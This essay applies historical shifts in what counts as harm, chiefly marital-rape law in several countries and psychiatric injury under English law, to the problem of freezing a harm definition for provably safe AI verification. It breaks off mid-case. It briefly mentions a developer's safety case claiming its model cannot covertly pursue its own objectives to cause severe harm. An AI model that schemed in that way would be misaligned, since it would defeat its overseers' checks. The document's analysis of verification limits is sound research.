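# Past changes in what counts as harm, and what they show about freezing a definition of harm for AI

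## What is a frozen definition of harm, and how can history test it?

To harm someone is, roughly, to leave them worse off in a way that matters. Law, medicine and moral philosophy all use the idea, but people have never fully agreed on which acts count as harm, and their views change over time. Over the past century or so, the law, prevailing opinion or both have changed in many countries on marital rape, psychological abuse, hitting children and same-sex relationships.

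A society can cope with changes in what counts as harm because judges and legislators revise its rules. But a proof that an AI system will never cause harm needs an exact definition of harm. Computer scientists who want such a proof must therefore write a harm predicate, a rule that classifies an act or outcome as harmful or not harmful. Freezing the definition means fixing it at one date, with no procedure for revising it. We can't observe what a definition frozen today would do over the next seventy years, but we can take the definition people would have written in, say, 1950 and work out which acts it would have allowed and which it would have blocked.

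### Why a proof of safety needs a definition

The proof-based approach is called guaranteed safe AI, after the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024). They argue that testers can miss serious failures, so a clean test record gives no guarantee. They want a system to come with a proof, or at least a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. Their approach has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions change the world. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that checks the system against the specification, using the world model to work out what the system's actions would lead to.

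A specification is a function $\psi(\pi, m)$ that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy $\pi$ (the system's rule for choosing actions) and a world model $m$. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result lies in a permissible range. So the guarantee holds only relative to $m$ and $\psi$. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification over $n$ steps should meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step and a hundred steps, that bound is about 90%.

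This discount does not help with a mistake in $\psi$. If the specification omits some kind of injury, the verifier can correctly certify a system that inflicts it.

One of the first example specifications that Dalrymple and colleagues give is that an AI system should never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. They admit that this requires formal definitions of harm and causation, neither of which is easy to produce. They call harm "a vague predicate", meaning that people dispute whether some edge cases involve harm at all. They also warn against replacing harm with something easier to measure, since a proxy that tracks harm well in normal situations can stop tracking it once a capable system optimises for the proxy.

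Vagueness in this sense concerns borderline cases at a single moment. Historical change is a different and arguably worse problem for a drafter, because nearly everyone may consider something clearly harmful in one decade and clearly harmless some decades later, or the reverse. A drafter can mark borderline cases for special care, but it is much harder to mark a case that no one involved in the drafting finds difficult.

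One reason to fix a definition of harm is that a verifier needs a target that doesn't change during verification. Dalrymple and colleagues add practical reasons for settling on one specification. Regulators and the public can read and debate it. Parties who do not trust one another can each check a system against the same text, much as states check compliance with nuclear treaties. The expensive work also gets done only once. After that, developers could use a satisfactory specification to verify each new system at much lower cost, which weakens the incentive to skip safety work.

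None of these reasons requires the definition to be permanent. Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to determine the risk criteria that a specification encodes, and they allow several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them. They also describe deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Repeated verification doesn't prevent freezing by itself, because checking a system every year against an unchanged specification reproduces the same errors. It helps only if somebody uses the renewal date to reconsider the specification. A permanent freeze is therefore the extreme end of a range of options. It is worth studying because reusing a definition is what saves work, and each reuse makes the definition harder to change later.

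### Harm as a yes-or-no variable

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work on the verifier and show where a definition of harm enters the calculation. Their system keeps many candidate theories of how the world works and weights them by how well they fit the data. The variable $H$ is 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. Before the AI agent takes an action $a$ in a state $s$, a guardrail estimates the probability that $H = 1$ and rejects the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. In one version, the guardrail uses the most pessimistic theory that remains credible.

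The probability of harm can come from what Bengio and colleagues call "a fixed specification" of which states are harmful. Under a theory $\tau$ it is then

$$P(H=1 \mid s,a) = \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s,a)\; P_{\text{harm}}(H=1 \mid s').$$

The first factor, the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, comes from the world model. The second, which is 1 if that state counts as harm and 0 if it doesn't, comes from the definition of harm. Suppose an action leads to a particular state with probability 0.9. If the definition assigns that state a 1, the action has at least a 90% chance of causing harm, and any sensible guardrail stops it. If the definition assigns it a 0, the state adds nothing to the sum, however accurately the system predicted it.

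The method Bengio and colleagues propose works with any definition of harm that yields a yes-or-no event, so it does not require a fixed specification. It can represent uncertainty about what a natural-language definition means by assigning probabilities to several readings. This is an alternative to freezing a definition, but the method's mathematical bounds depend on the true theory having some probability at the outset. If the drafters give a reading of "harm" zero probability, no amount of later data can raise that probability.

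They leave the content of the definition to future work. In their experiment, the agent chooses among ten arms of a simulated slot machine, and harm occurs when a payout exceeds a preset threshold and the machine explodes. This is a good way to test a guardrail, and it shows how much of the mathematics can be done with harm as a placeholder. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its safety theorems assume no particular mathematical definition of harm and refer to an event that the designer specifies.

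Someone eventually has to define severe harm, even if the developer does not. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, in which it claimed that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own objectives. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found no definition of "severe harm" in it. DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. The outside reviewers replied that they could not review a claim about an undefined property, and adopted their own thresholds: losses above one billion dollars, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Both positions are reasonable, and together they explain how a small group can end up setting a definition that it thinks society ought to supply.

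Current engineering work mostly avoids the problem by keeping its scope narrow. *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), now aims to model and verify critical cyber and cyber-physical systems. A specification for such a system may not need a general account of harm, as when it requires that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials. But ARIA's research questions include how to widen the range of systems for which people can write safety-relevant specifications, and a general definition becomes harder to avoid as that range widens.

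### The causal definition of harm

Drafters will find little to copy in the philosophical literature on harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley, who calls the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and thinks it should be replaced. The paper proposes a formal definition anyway, which Dalrymple and colleagues, including Halpern, present in an appendix as an appealing starting point.

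The definition starts from a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations that give each variable's value in terms of others. One can intervene on the model by setting a variable by hand and recomputing everything downstream. Beckers and colleagues add two things. Each possible outcome $o$ for a person receives a utility $u(o)$ between 0 and 1, a measure of how good it is for them. And the model contains a default utility $d$, the normal level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. An act $x$ with outcome $o$ then harms the person if two conditions hold:

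- H1: $u(o) < d$. The outcome falls below the default.
- H2: there is an alternative act $x'$ and an outcome $o'$ such that doing $x$ rather than $x'$ caused $o$ rather than $o'$, and $u(o) < u(o')$. The act made the difference between this outcome and a better one.

"Caused" here means more than "would not have happened otherwise". Beckers and colleagues borrow the example of Batman, who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so by a plain counterfactual test, it did not harm him. Their notion of cause lets us remove the heart attack while keeping some facts as they actually were, here that the cannonball did not kill him. By that test, the heart attack did harm him. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also separates causal accounts of harm from counterfactual ones.

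H1 separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. Without it, declining to give someone a present would count as harming them.

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a restaurant. In Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), *Quantifying Harm*, Alice has a bill of 100 dollars, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100. Custom calls for a 20% tip, so the default utility is 0.2. The restaurant takes tips only in cash. The size of the harm is the gap between the actual utility and either the default or the best available alternative, whichever is lower:

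$$\text{harm} = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(d,\,u(o')) - u(o)\bigr).$$

If Alice has only 5 dollars and leaves all of it, the waiter gets less than the default, but she could not have left more, so there is no harm. If she leaves 1 of her 5 dollars, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. The table applies the same formula to more cases.

| Cash Alice has | Tip | Default utility | Below default (H1)? | Better tip possible (H2)? | Harm |
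|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.2 | yes | no | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | yes | yes | 0.04 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.2 | yes | yes | 0.15 |
| 30 | 25 | 0.2 | no | yes | 0 |
| 30 | 5 | 0 | no | yes | 0 |

In both the third and last rows, Alice has the same money, leaves the same tip and could have left more, but the verdicts differ because the defaults differ. Beckers and colleagues give a similar example: a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. They give no general recipe for choosing the default. They regard its flexibility as a strength, since two people who disagree (about euthanasia, for instance) can trace their disagreement to the number each uses as the default. But for someone who has to fix that number in advance, the formula leaves a large part of the moral question open.

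The default is one of several inputs that people must supply to the formula. They must also choose a utility function and decide whose it is; Beckers and colleagues remark that when a parent refuses a child ice cream, one might use the parent's idea of what is good for the child. People must also choose which outcomes the model distinguishes and which alternative acts it considers. To illustrate the choice of alternatives, Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob, to avoid a worse crash with a stationary car. The manufacturer's model contains two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing. On that model the car harmed Bob, but doing nothing would have left him worse off. Bob's model adds a third option, alerting him so that he could steer round the obstacle, so on his model the manufacturer can't excuse the harm by saying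 that the only alternative was worse.

### What exactly gets frozen

"Freezing the definition" could mean at least three things, and they would age differently.

People can freeze only the wording of a definition, such as "the system must not injure anyone's health", while judges, users or an AI system go on interpreting it. Dalrymple and colleagues place a natural-language specification interpreted by a black-box AI system near the bottom of their safety scale, because nobody can verify the interpretation. But because the interpretation isn't fixed, what the words cover can also change without anyone rewriting them.

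One way to freeze a definition of harm is to write a specification that lists the forbidden acts or states and permits everything else. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend one such application for the near term, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A list is easy to verify, but it permits anything the drafters left out, whether they decided against listing it or never thought of it.

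Or people can freeze every parameter: the utility function, the default, the outcomes and alternatives in the model, and the weights of any neural network that the specification uses to recognise a concept. This is the strictest freeze, and the one that a once-and-for-all proof most naturally calls for. Beckers and colleagues note that the default is, in general, a function of context, although a single number suffices in their examples. A drafter therefore still has a choice, easily overlooked, between freezing a number and freezing a rule. Freezing the rule "whatever tip is customary here", rather than the number 0.2, lets the default tip change with custom, so the drafter accepts whatever custom turns out to be.

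### Running the test

We can test a frozen definition of harm against history by writing down the definition people would have given at an earlier date and applying it to cases that people later judged differently.

1. Choose a date and a place. The tipping example already shows that the place can change the answer.
2. Choose whose view to encode. The candidates are the statutes in force, the decisions of the courts, majority opinion, and the people who dissented at the time.
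3. Write the definition down as words, as a list of cases or as a full set of parameters, and allow no later amendments.
4. Describe the case in plain facts and apply the definition. The description should not settle the matter by its vocabulary: "a man cut a woman open with a knife" and "a surgeon operated" can both be true of one event.
5. Compare the result with the later judgment. If the old definition permits an act that the later one counts as harmful, record a missed harm. If the old definition forbids an act as harmful and the later one does not, record a false harm.

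An example with tips shows both errors. Suppose drafters in a country without tipping fix the default at 0, and over the next thirty years waiters come to depend on tips of 20%. A customer with 30 dollars leaves 5. This is a missed harm, because the harm is 0 under the frozen definition and 0.15 under the later one. Now suppose the drafters fix the default at 0.2 and the country later moves to service charges and proper wages. If a customer leaves nothing, the result is a false harm, because the harm is still 0.2 under the frozen definition but 0 under the later one.

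In a certified AI system, the proof does not rule out a missed harm, so the system may do it or help with it and still count as safe. With a false harm, the system has to refuse something that people have come to regard as innocent. Checking the system against its specification would not reveal either error, because the system meets the specification in both cases.

The choice of source in step 2 probably matters most. If the statutes, courts and majority opinion of a given year were all wrong in the same way, careful drafting from any of them would not have avoided the error. If dissenters that year already held the later view, the knowledge was available, and the error came from the choice of whom to ask. Hindsight makes that choice look easier than it was, because dissenters disagree with the majority in many directions and only some of them anticipate later opinion.

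### What the test takes for granted

Law is the most convenient evidence of what people thought in an earlier period, but it records moral opinion imperfectly. A statute can remain in force for decades after the beliefs that produced it have faded, or be passed before most people agree with it. Police and prosecutors may ignore conduct that is still illegal. Surveys can correct for this where they exist, but for earlier dates there may be little evidence besides statutes, judgments and the writings of people who were not typical.

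Criminal law also leaves out many acts that nearly everyone considers harmful, such as a cruel lie to a friend, so the absence of an offence does not prove that people saw no harm. Using criminal law as the definition will therefore exaggerate the number of missed harms. It can exaggerate the number of false harms too, because legislatures forbid some things for reasons other than harm, including religion, public order and revenue. Each historical case needs some evidence of the reasons people gave as well as of the rule they had.

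The test uses the later view as its standard, and the labels "missed" and "false" depend on that choice. A reader who thinks the earlier view was right can swap the labels, but the two views will still disagree. By itself, the comparison shows only that people living under a frozen definition would have come to disagree with it. Whether their views changed for the better needs a separate argument.

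A historical test uses cases chosen because judgments about them changed. A 1950 definition of harm would also have covered murder, poisoning and arson, and judgments about those have not changed. The test can therefore show that freezing a definition would have led to certain errors, and how, but it cannot show what share of all judgments based on that definition would have been wrong.

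## What would an earlier definition have said about rape within marriage?

For most of the twentieth century, a man who forced his wife to have sex did not commit rape under English law. Countries that took their criminal law from England generally had the same rule, and some still do. The case suits the historical test because the old rule was written down in one sentence with a stated reason, and because we can still read the facts of cases in which courts applied it.

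### Hale's rule

The sentence comes from Sir Matthew Hale, an English chief justice who died in 1676. In his *History of the Pleas of the Crown*, published in 1736, he wrote that a husband cannot be guilty of raping his lawful wife, because by the marriage contract "the wife hath given herself up in this kind unto her husband" and she cannot take that back. In the leading speech in the House of Lords' *R v R* (1991), Lord Keith could find no similar statement by any earlier English commentator. East repeated Hale's rule in an 1803 treatise, as did Archbold in 1822, and lawyers took it to be the law, though for more than 150 years no court seems to have examined it in a reported case. A drafter in 1860 who looked up rape in a standard work would probably have copied the rule without questioning it.

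Hale's rule is easy to turn into a harm predicate. Let $I$ be 1 if a man has intercourse with a woman, $C$ be 1 if she agrees to it at the time, and $M$ be 1 if the two are married to each other. Then

$$\text{rape} = I \times (1 - C) \times (1 - M).$$

For an unmarried couple, the result depends on $C$. For a married couple, the last factor is 0, so the result is 0 whether the wife agrees or refuses. A drafter could instead encode Hale's theory that a wife gave her consent at the wedding by dropping $M$ and setting $C$ to 1 for every wife, which would give the same results.

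The answer depends heavily on how the facts are described. On Hale's theory, "he had intercourse with her without her consent" could not be true of a wife, whereas "she said no, and he held her down" is true on any theory.

### How courts applied the rule and narrowed it

The first reported case to consider Hale's proposition was *R v Clarence* (1888). Charles Clarence knew that he had gonorrhoea, did not tell his wife, and infected her. A jury convicted him of inflicting grievous bodily harm and of an assault causing actual bodily harm. On appeal, the judges quashed both convictions by nine to four. The majority reasoned, broadly, that there was no assault because Clarence's wife had agreed to the intercourse, though without knowing of the disease. They also reasoned that an infection was not the kind of direct violence the statute covered. The old law could therefore fail to punish the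 infliction of a serious physical illness as well as a violation of consent.

Several judges discussed what would have followed if Clarence's wife had refused, though nobody had accused him of rape. Hawkins, who would have upheld the convictions, accepted that a husband had an irrevocable privilege of intercourse but denied that it extended to infecting his wife. Wills was not prepared to agree that rape between spouses was impossible, and Field thought a wife might sometimes lawfully refuse. None of them had to decide the point, and Hale's rule survived.

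Judges started to make exceptions in 1949. In *R v Clarke*, magistrates had already made an order that released the wife from any duty to live with her husband, and the trial judge held that this order had also revoked her consent to sex. *R v Miller* (1954) limited that exception. Miller's wife had left him and petitioned for divorce, but the court had not finished hearing the petition when he forced her to have intercourse. Mr Justice Lynskey ruled that the petition alone did not revoke her consent, so Miller could not be guilty of rape. He also ruled that a husband had no right to use force to get what the law entitled him to, so Miller could be guilty of an assault causing actual bodily harm. The harm was the hysterical and nervous state in which the attack left her.

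By the late 1970s, a wife's implied consent also ended with a decree nisi (the provisional stage of a divorce) or with her husband's formal promise to a court to leave her alone. In *R v Kowalski* (1988), the Court of Appeal limited the exemption to vaginal intercourse, the only act that then counted as rape. A husband who forced his wife into oral sex was therefore guilty of indecent assault, but forcing her into intercourse was still not rape.

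Expert opinion had not moved much further than the courts. In 1984 a majority of the Criminal Law Revision Committee, which advised the British government on reform, decided against abolishing the exemption for couples who lived together. In a fairly explicit judgment about harm, the majority thought that when a husband injured his wife, his conduct was serious because of the injury and not the intercourse.

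### R v R

The man known as R married in August 1984. His wife left him on 21 October 1989, took their son to her parents' house, and wrote that she intended to seek a divorce. On 12 November, while her parents were out, he forced his way in and tried to have intercourse with her against her will, squeezing her neck with both hands. Neither spouse had started divorce proceedings or obtained a court order, so on the reasoning in *Miller* he could not be guilty of rape or attempted rape.

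The trial judge, Mr Justice Owen, held in July 1990 that a wife could withdraw her implied consent by moving out and making her refusal clear. R then pleaded guilty to attempted rape and assault, received sentences of three years and eighteen months, and appealed. The case reached the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, in 1991.

His lawyers had a strong technical argument. The Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 1976 defined rape as "unlawful sexual intercourse" with a woman who does not consent, and older statutes often used "unlawful" to mean "outside marriage". If the word had that meaning in the 1976 Act, Parliament had enacted the exemption and the judges had no power to remove it. In *Regina v J*, a case of the same period about another wife who had left her husband, Mr Justice Rougier accepted the argument and threw out the charge.

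The Lords unanimously rejected the reading of "unlawful" as "outside marriage". Intercourse outside marriage was not against the law, so "unlawful" was an odd word for it. Taken literally, that reading would also have removed the exceptions for separated wives, unless the judges added a qualification that Parliament had not written. Intercourse with any woman who does not consent is unlawful anyway, so the Lords treated the word as adding nothing. Parliament removed it from the definition in 1994.

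Lord Keith dropped the exemption itself because the position of wives had changed "out of all recognition" since Hale's time, and people now regarded marriage as a partnership of equals. Hale's proposition implied that a wife consented to sex on every future occasion, whatever her health and however she felt, and Lord Keith thought no reasonable person could still accept this. He relied on a 1989 Scottish decision in which Lord Emslie also argued that, since everyone agreed a wife does not consent to assault, there was no plausible ground for treating her as consenting to intercourse obtained by assault.

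Both judges reasoned from the wife's status. Once she counted as her husband's equal, the ordinary rule about consent applied to her. Neither judge cited any new finding about what forced sex does to a wife. Better measurement of injuries would not have led a 1960 drafter to the same conclusion, because the rule then in force gave no weight to a wife's refusal. R and another husband complained in *S.W. v. United Kingdom* and its companion case that they had been punished under a law made after the event, and they lost.

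Statewatch's *Rape in marriage* (1992) describes how, before 1991, a wife whose husband had raped her had to seek help through matrimonial law, which was slow and often required proof of physical violence. In effect, she had to show some other harm that the law already recognised.

### The United States

American states inherited Hale's rule, and many wrote it into statute by defining rape as an act against a woman other than the man's wife. In 1962 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and academics, published the Model Penal Code for legislatures to copy. Its definition of rape excluded wives, except those living apart under a court decree. It also excluded unmarried couples who lived as man and wife, which made the exemption wider than Hale's in that respect. The Code is about the closest historical example of a formal definition that experts drafted afresh around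 1960. They worked on it for years, and no existing statute bound them.

Reform came state by state and did not always last. South Dakota removed its exemption in 1975 and restored it two years later. Nebraska removed its exemption in 1976 and Oregon did so in 1977. Oregon's change led in 1978 to *Oregon v. Rideout*, the first widely known American trial of a man for raping a wife he was living with. Greta Rideout testified that her husband John had beaten her and forced her to have sex. The jury acquitted him that December. A new definition lets a prosecutor bring a case, but jurors still decide whom to believe, and some may hold the older view.

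*People v. Liberta* (1984) concerned whether the exemption was constitutional. In 1981, Mario Liberta was living apart from his wife under a court order when he took her to a motel and raped her with their young son in the room. New York's statute exempted husbands but treated couples separated by such an order as unmarried, so a jury could convict him. He appealed, arguing that the law discriminated against him because it exempted husbands who lived at home. New York's highest court agreed that the distinction had no rational basis, but it abolished the exemption for everyone and upheld his conviction.

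The New York judges rejected each defence of the exemption. They called implied consent a fiction. They did not think that marital privacy protected violent acts, or that a couple had much left to reconcile once the marriage had become this violent. They answered the claim that rape by a husband is less serious than other rape by citing studies that had found it frequently violent and generally more traumatic. Evidence about how serious the injury was therefore played a part in New York, unlike in London.

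By 1993 every state could prosecute a husband for raping his wife under at least one of its sexual offence laws, but many kept partial exemptions. Some required proof of more force than in a case against a stranger, some gave a wife only a short time to report the crime, and some exempted a husband whose wife could not consent because she was asleep, drugged or mentally disabled. In Minnesota a woman found videos of her husband assaulting her while she lay unconscious, and prosecutors had to drop the most serious charge because state law gave a defence to people in a "voluntary relationship". The legislature repealed that defence in 2019. Ohio removed most of its remaining exemptions in 2024.

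### People who already called it an injury

Plenty of people recognized the harm of rape within marriage before the 1970s and wrote about it. John Stuart Mill argued in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that a wife was in one respect worse off than a female slave, who in Christian countries at least had an acknowledged right to refuse her master sex. A husband, Mill wrote, could force on his wife "the lowest degradation of a human being", that of being made the instrument of an animal function against her inclinations.

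In 1880 the English campaigner Elizabeth Wolstenholme Elmy attacked a draft criminal code that excluded wives from its definition of rape. Until then the exemption had rested on textbooks, and she objected that Parliament would be putting it into statute for the first time. The code never passed. Her worry proved sound a century later, when a single ambiguous word in a statute, "unlawful", nearly stopped the courts from correcting the rule.

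Jill Elaine Hasday's *Contest and Consent* (2000), a history of marital rape, documents a long American campaign against it. Lucy Stone, a women's rights leader, wrote in 1855 that the rights to vote and own property meant little to her if she could not control the uses of her own body. In 1886 the Kansas editor Moses Harman printed a letter about a man who had forced himself on his wife while she was recovering from surgery after childbirth, injuring her badly. The letter's writer asked whether the law would call this rape. Federal prosecutors charged Harman with obscenity, and he went to prison. The law thus missed the harm in the husband's act and treated publishing the letter as a harm, though most people would now say it was not one.

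Hasday argues that people in the twentieth century largely forgot this dispute. Later defenders of the exemption tended to present it as good for both spouses, which hid both the injury and the conflict of interest between them.

The dissenters were a minority, though, and they did not agree on a remedy. Many wanted wives to have a recognised right to refuse sex, or an easier divorce, but did not ask for husbands to be imprisoned. They offered little that could be copied into a criminal statute, but by the 1850s they had described the injury clearly enough for it to be included in a definition of harm.

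### The law in 2026

Counts of the countries that still exempt husbands differ widely. *Marital rape still legal in most of South Asia* (2026), a news report on a study by a coalition of women's organisations, says nearly three dozen countries do not recognise the crime. The Pioneer's *The global failure to protect women* gives 112. The most likely explanation is that some counts include only express exemptions, while others add every country whose statute does not mention marriage. According to Human Dignity Trust, a legal charity, many countries do not address the matter in legislation, while in some Commonwealth jurisdictions the immunity remains as a blanket exemption or as a defence in limited circumstances. Dabbous (2025) reports that none of the 22 members of the Arab League explicitly makes marital rape a crime.

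UN Women (2026), a more official source, reports that 54% of countries lack a consent-based definition of rape. This figure doesn't measure how many countries exempt husbands, because a country can define rape by force and still apply that definition within marriage.

A yes-or-no answer also leaves out differences of degree. Nepal and Bhutan have criminalised rape by a husband, but *Marital rape still legal in most of South Asia* notes that their penalties are light. A Nepali husband faces at most five years in prison, compared with six to twenty for other rapists, and a Bhutanese husband faces between one month and one year. Afghanistan's new penal code does not mention marital rape. Under that code, a husband can be prosecuted for violence only if he breaks his wife's bones or leaves visible wounds or serious injuries, and the maximum sentence is fifteen days in prison.

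India has come closer than most countries to testing what happens when a definition of harm is frozen. Under the marital exception in its colonial penal code of 1860, a man's intercourse with his wife was not rape if she was ten or older. In 1890 a Calcutta court tried the husband of Phulmoni Dasi, a girl of about ten or eleven who had died from injuries caused by intercourse. The court treated her as over ten, so he could not be convicted of rape, and the jury convicted him of causing grievous hurt by a rash or negligent act. The colonial government raised the age to twelve in 1891, and legislators and judges later raised it in stages to eighteen, but they left the exception itself in place.

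After a gang rape and murder in Delhi in 2012, India's Parliament extended the definition of rape beyond penile penetration. It also widened the marital exception from "sexual intercourse" to "sexual intercourse or sexual acts", as NewsX's *Can A Husband Be Charged With Rape?* recounts. A new penal code replaced the old one on 1 July 2024, and its section 63 repeats the exception. The doctrine that India inherited from England is therefore still in force there, although England dropped it in 1991.

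Petitioners have asked India's Supreme Court to strike down the exception. One appeal comes from the Delhi High Court, where the two judges hearing the case disagreed in May 2022, according to The Pioneer's *SC to begin final hearing on pleas concerning marital rape* (2026). Another concerns a Karnataka High Court ruling that the exception is not absolute and that a husband could stand trial for rape. The Supreme Court has scheduled final hearings to begin on 9 December 2026.

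At a hearing in September 2026, the judges accepted that marriage does not extinguish a woman's autonomy. According to ETV Bharat's *SC Questions Prosecution Of Husbands Amid Marital Rape Exception Challenge* (2026), they also observed that the exception does not protect a husband who causes grievous injury or death. That is close to the position in English law after Lynskey's 1954 ruling.

In its affidavit of October 2024, the Indian government accepted that a wife keeps the right to refuse sex and that violating this right should have legal consequences. It asked the court to defer to Parliament's view that the exception helps to preserve marriage. Unlike Hale, who denied that a wife could refuse at all, the government concedes the wrong but argues that it should not be called or punished as rape. Someone who built a harm predicate from the Indian rape statute alone would record "no harm",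 which is not what the statute's defenders now claim.

Rape within marriage can be a crime in a legal system in which refusing sex counts as fault in a divorce. French courts had accepted since the early 1990s that a husband could be guilty of raping his wife, but civil law also allowed a judge to grant a divorce for one spouse's fault, and refusing sex could qualify. When H.W. sued her husband for divorce in 2015, he replied that she had neglected her marital duties for years, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Refusal of sex on demand in marriage still considered "fault"* (2025). An appeal court granted the divorce in 2019 and blamed her alone. France's highest civil court dismissed her challenge.

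She won her case at the European Court of Human Rights, *H.W. v. France* (2025). The judges found unanimously that France had violated her right to respect for private life, and held that consenting to marry does not imply consenting to future sex. The court objected that the French idea of marital duties "took no account whatsoever of consent", according to its notice of the ruling, *Judgment concerning France* (2025). Draghici (2025) points out in *Fault-Based Divorce for Breach of Conjugal Duties* that the court had long been reluctant to interfere with national divorce law.

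Some people still object to the ruling. The European Centre for Law and Justice, a campaign group, argues in *How the ECHR is Destroying Marriage and Family* that it leaves civil marriage with no clear purpose. The speeches in *R v R* were also mainly about what marriage is for.

### The verdicts for 1860, 1960 and 1990

The table applies the law of England in 1860, 1960, 1990 and today to four cases in which a man has intercourse with his wife after she has refused. "Permitted" means that the intercourse does not count as harm under the definition.

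| Facts | 1860 | 1960 | 1990 | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They live together and he causes no other injury | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted, on most authority | Harm |
| They live together and he injures her | Probably only the injury counts | Only the injury counts | Only the injury counts, on most authority | Both count |
| She has moved out, without a court order | Permitted | Permitted | Disputed | Harm |
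| A court has ordered their separation | Permitted | Harm | Harm | Harm |

An AI system verified against the 1860 or the 1960 definition could have advised a husband on how to have sex with his wife against her will, as long as he did not otherwise injure her, and its certificate would have remained valid. Several new exceptions appeared between 1960 and 1990, but the first row barely changed.

Asking different people would have changed some of these answers. In 1860 the textbooks were unanimous, so a drafter would have had to go to campaigners such as Stone to find a different view. Mill's *On Liberty*, published a year earlier, argued that society may restrain people only to prevent harm to others. It mentions the despotic power of husbands but not forced sex, so a drafter could have adopted its principle and still followed Hale on rape within marriage.

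The problem was worse in 1960, because the nineteenth-century argument had faded and the most careful experts available were writing the marital rape exemption into the new Model Penal Code.

By 1990 the answer depended on the judge. Owen held that a wife could end her implied consent by leaving. Rougier held that Parliament had preserved the husband's exemption. A third trial judge, Simon Brown, held in *R v C* that the exemption no longer existed. The Law Commission, the official body for law reform in England and Wales, had provisionally proposed abolishing it that September, and it had already ended in Scotland. A drafter in London who froze the majority view in 1990 would have fixed the old rule about a year before the House of Lords rejected it in October 1991.

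## When did injury to the mind begin to count as harm?

Miller was tried in 1954 for leaving his wife in a nervous state. The charge was assault causing "actual bodily harm", a phrase from the Offences against the Person Act 1861, which English prosecutors still use. Parliament has never replaced the words "bodily harm" in the Act, but judges have changed their minds about what those words cover. The Act shows that the meaning of a definition of harm can change even when its wording stays fixed.

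### What Victorian lawyers meant by bodily harm

The Offences against the Person Act 1861 has three main offences of bodily harm. Causing grievous bodily harm on purpose (section 18) carries up to life in prison. Inflicting it without that purpose (section 20) carries up to five years, as does an assault that causes actual bodily harm (section 47). These sections don't define "bodily harm", a phrase that was already old in 1861. Lord Justice Hobhouse traced its history in the Court of Appeal case *Regina v Mike Chan Fook* (1993). In 1858 a judge had told a jury that grievous harm need not be permanent or dangerous if it seriously interfered with "comfort or health". Judges used that formula for about a century, until the House of Lords decided that "bodily harm" needed no explanation and that "grievous" meant really serious.

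Psychiatry had barely begun in 1861, so the drafters almost certainly weren't thinking of mental illness, even though "comfort or health" sounds broad enough to include the mind.

Civil courts faced the question first, because people who fell ill after a fright sued for damages. In *Victorian Railway Commissioners v Coultas* (1888), a gatekeeper carelessly let Mary Coultas and her husband onto a level crossing as a train approached. The train missed them, but she suffered a severe shock and a miscarriage. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for the British colonies, refused her damages. Its judges called her case one of "mere sudden terror unaccompanied by any actual physical injury" and worried about "imaginary claims".

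Lawyers usually cite the Privy Council's 1888 decision as evidence that Victorian judges did not believe in mental injury. Kelly and Goold, in *Who's Afraid of Imaginary Claims?*, think this is largely a myth. Victorian doctors regarded nervous shock as a physical disorder of the spine or nervous system that could cause tremors, paralysis, blindness and miscarriage. The Privy Council had described a condition that the medicine of the time did not recognise, and had not counted a miscarriage as a physical injury. An Irish court had already accepted nervous shock as real damage in 1884. Someone defining harm in 1888 would therefore probably have got a better answer from a doctor than from the Privy Council.

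English judges soon stopped following *Coultas*. In *Wilkinson v Downton* (1897), a man told a publican's wife, as a joke, that her husband had broken both legs in an accident, and the court awarded her damages for the illness that followed. In 1901 a court allowed a claim for shock caused by carelessness, provided the victim had feared for her own safety. In 1925 judges extended this to fear for someone else's safety. In 1943 Lord Macmillan called it a "crude view" that the law should notice only injuries from physical impact.

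This change was smaller than it looks. Kelly and Goold point out that the claimant in nearly all the early cases was a pregnant woman with physical symptoms, so the judges were mostly compensating physical harm caused without a physical impact. Modern claimants sue for the mental condition itself, and since the 1980s the courts have required them to prove a recognised psychiatric illness. Grief or distress alone is not enough.

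### How "bodily" came to include the brain

The criminal courts took much longer to examine the question. In May 1991, Mike Chan Fook suspected that Sidney Martins, a French student lodging with Chan Fook's future mother-in-law, had stolen an engagement ring. He interrogated Martins, dragged him upstairs and locked him in his room. Martins tried to escape through the window on knotted bed sheets, fell, and broke his wrist.

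Prosecutors alleged that Chan Fook had hit Martins, and also that the fright alone amounted to actual bodily harm. They did not rely on the injuries from the fall. The trial judge told the jury that a hysterical or nervous condition could count as actual bodily harm, and the jury convicted Chan Fook.

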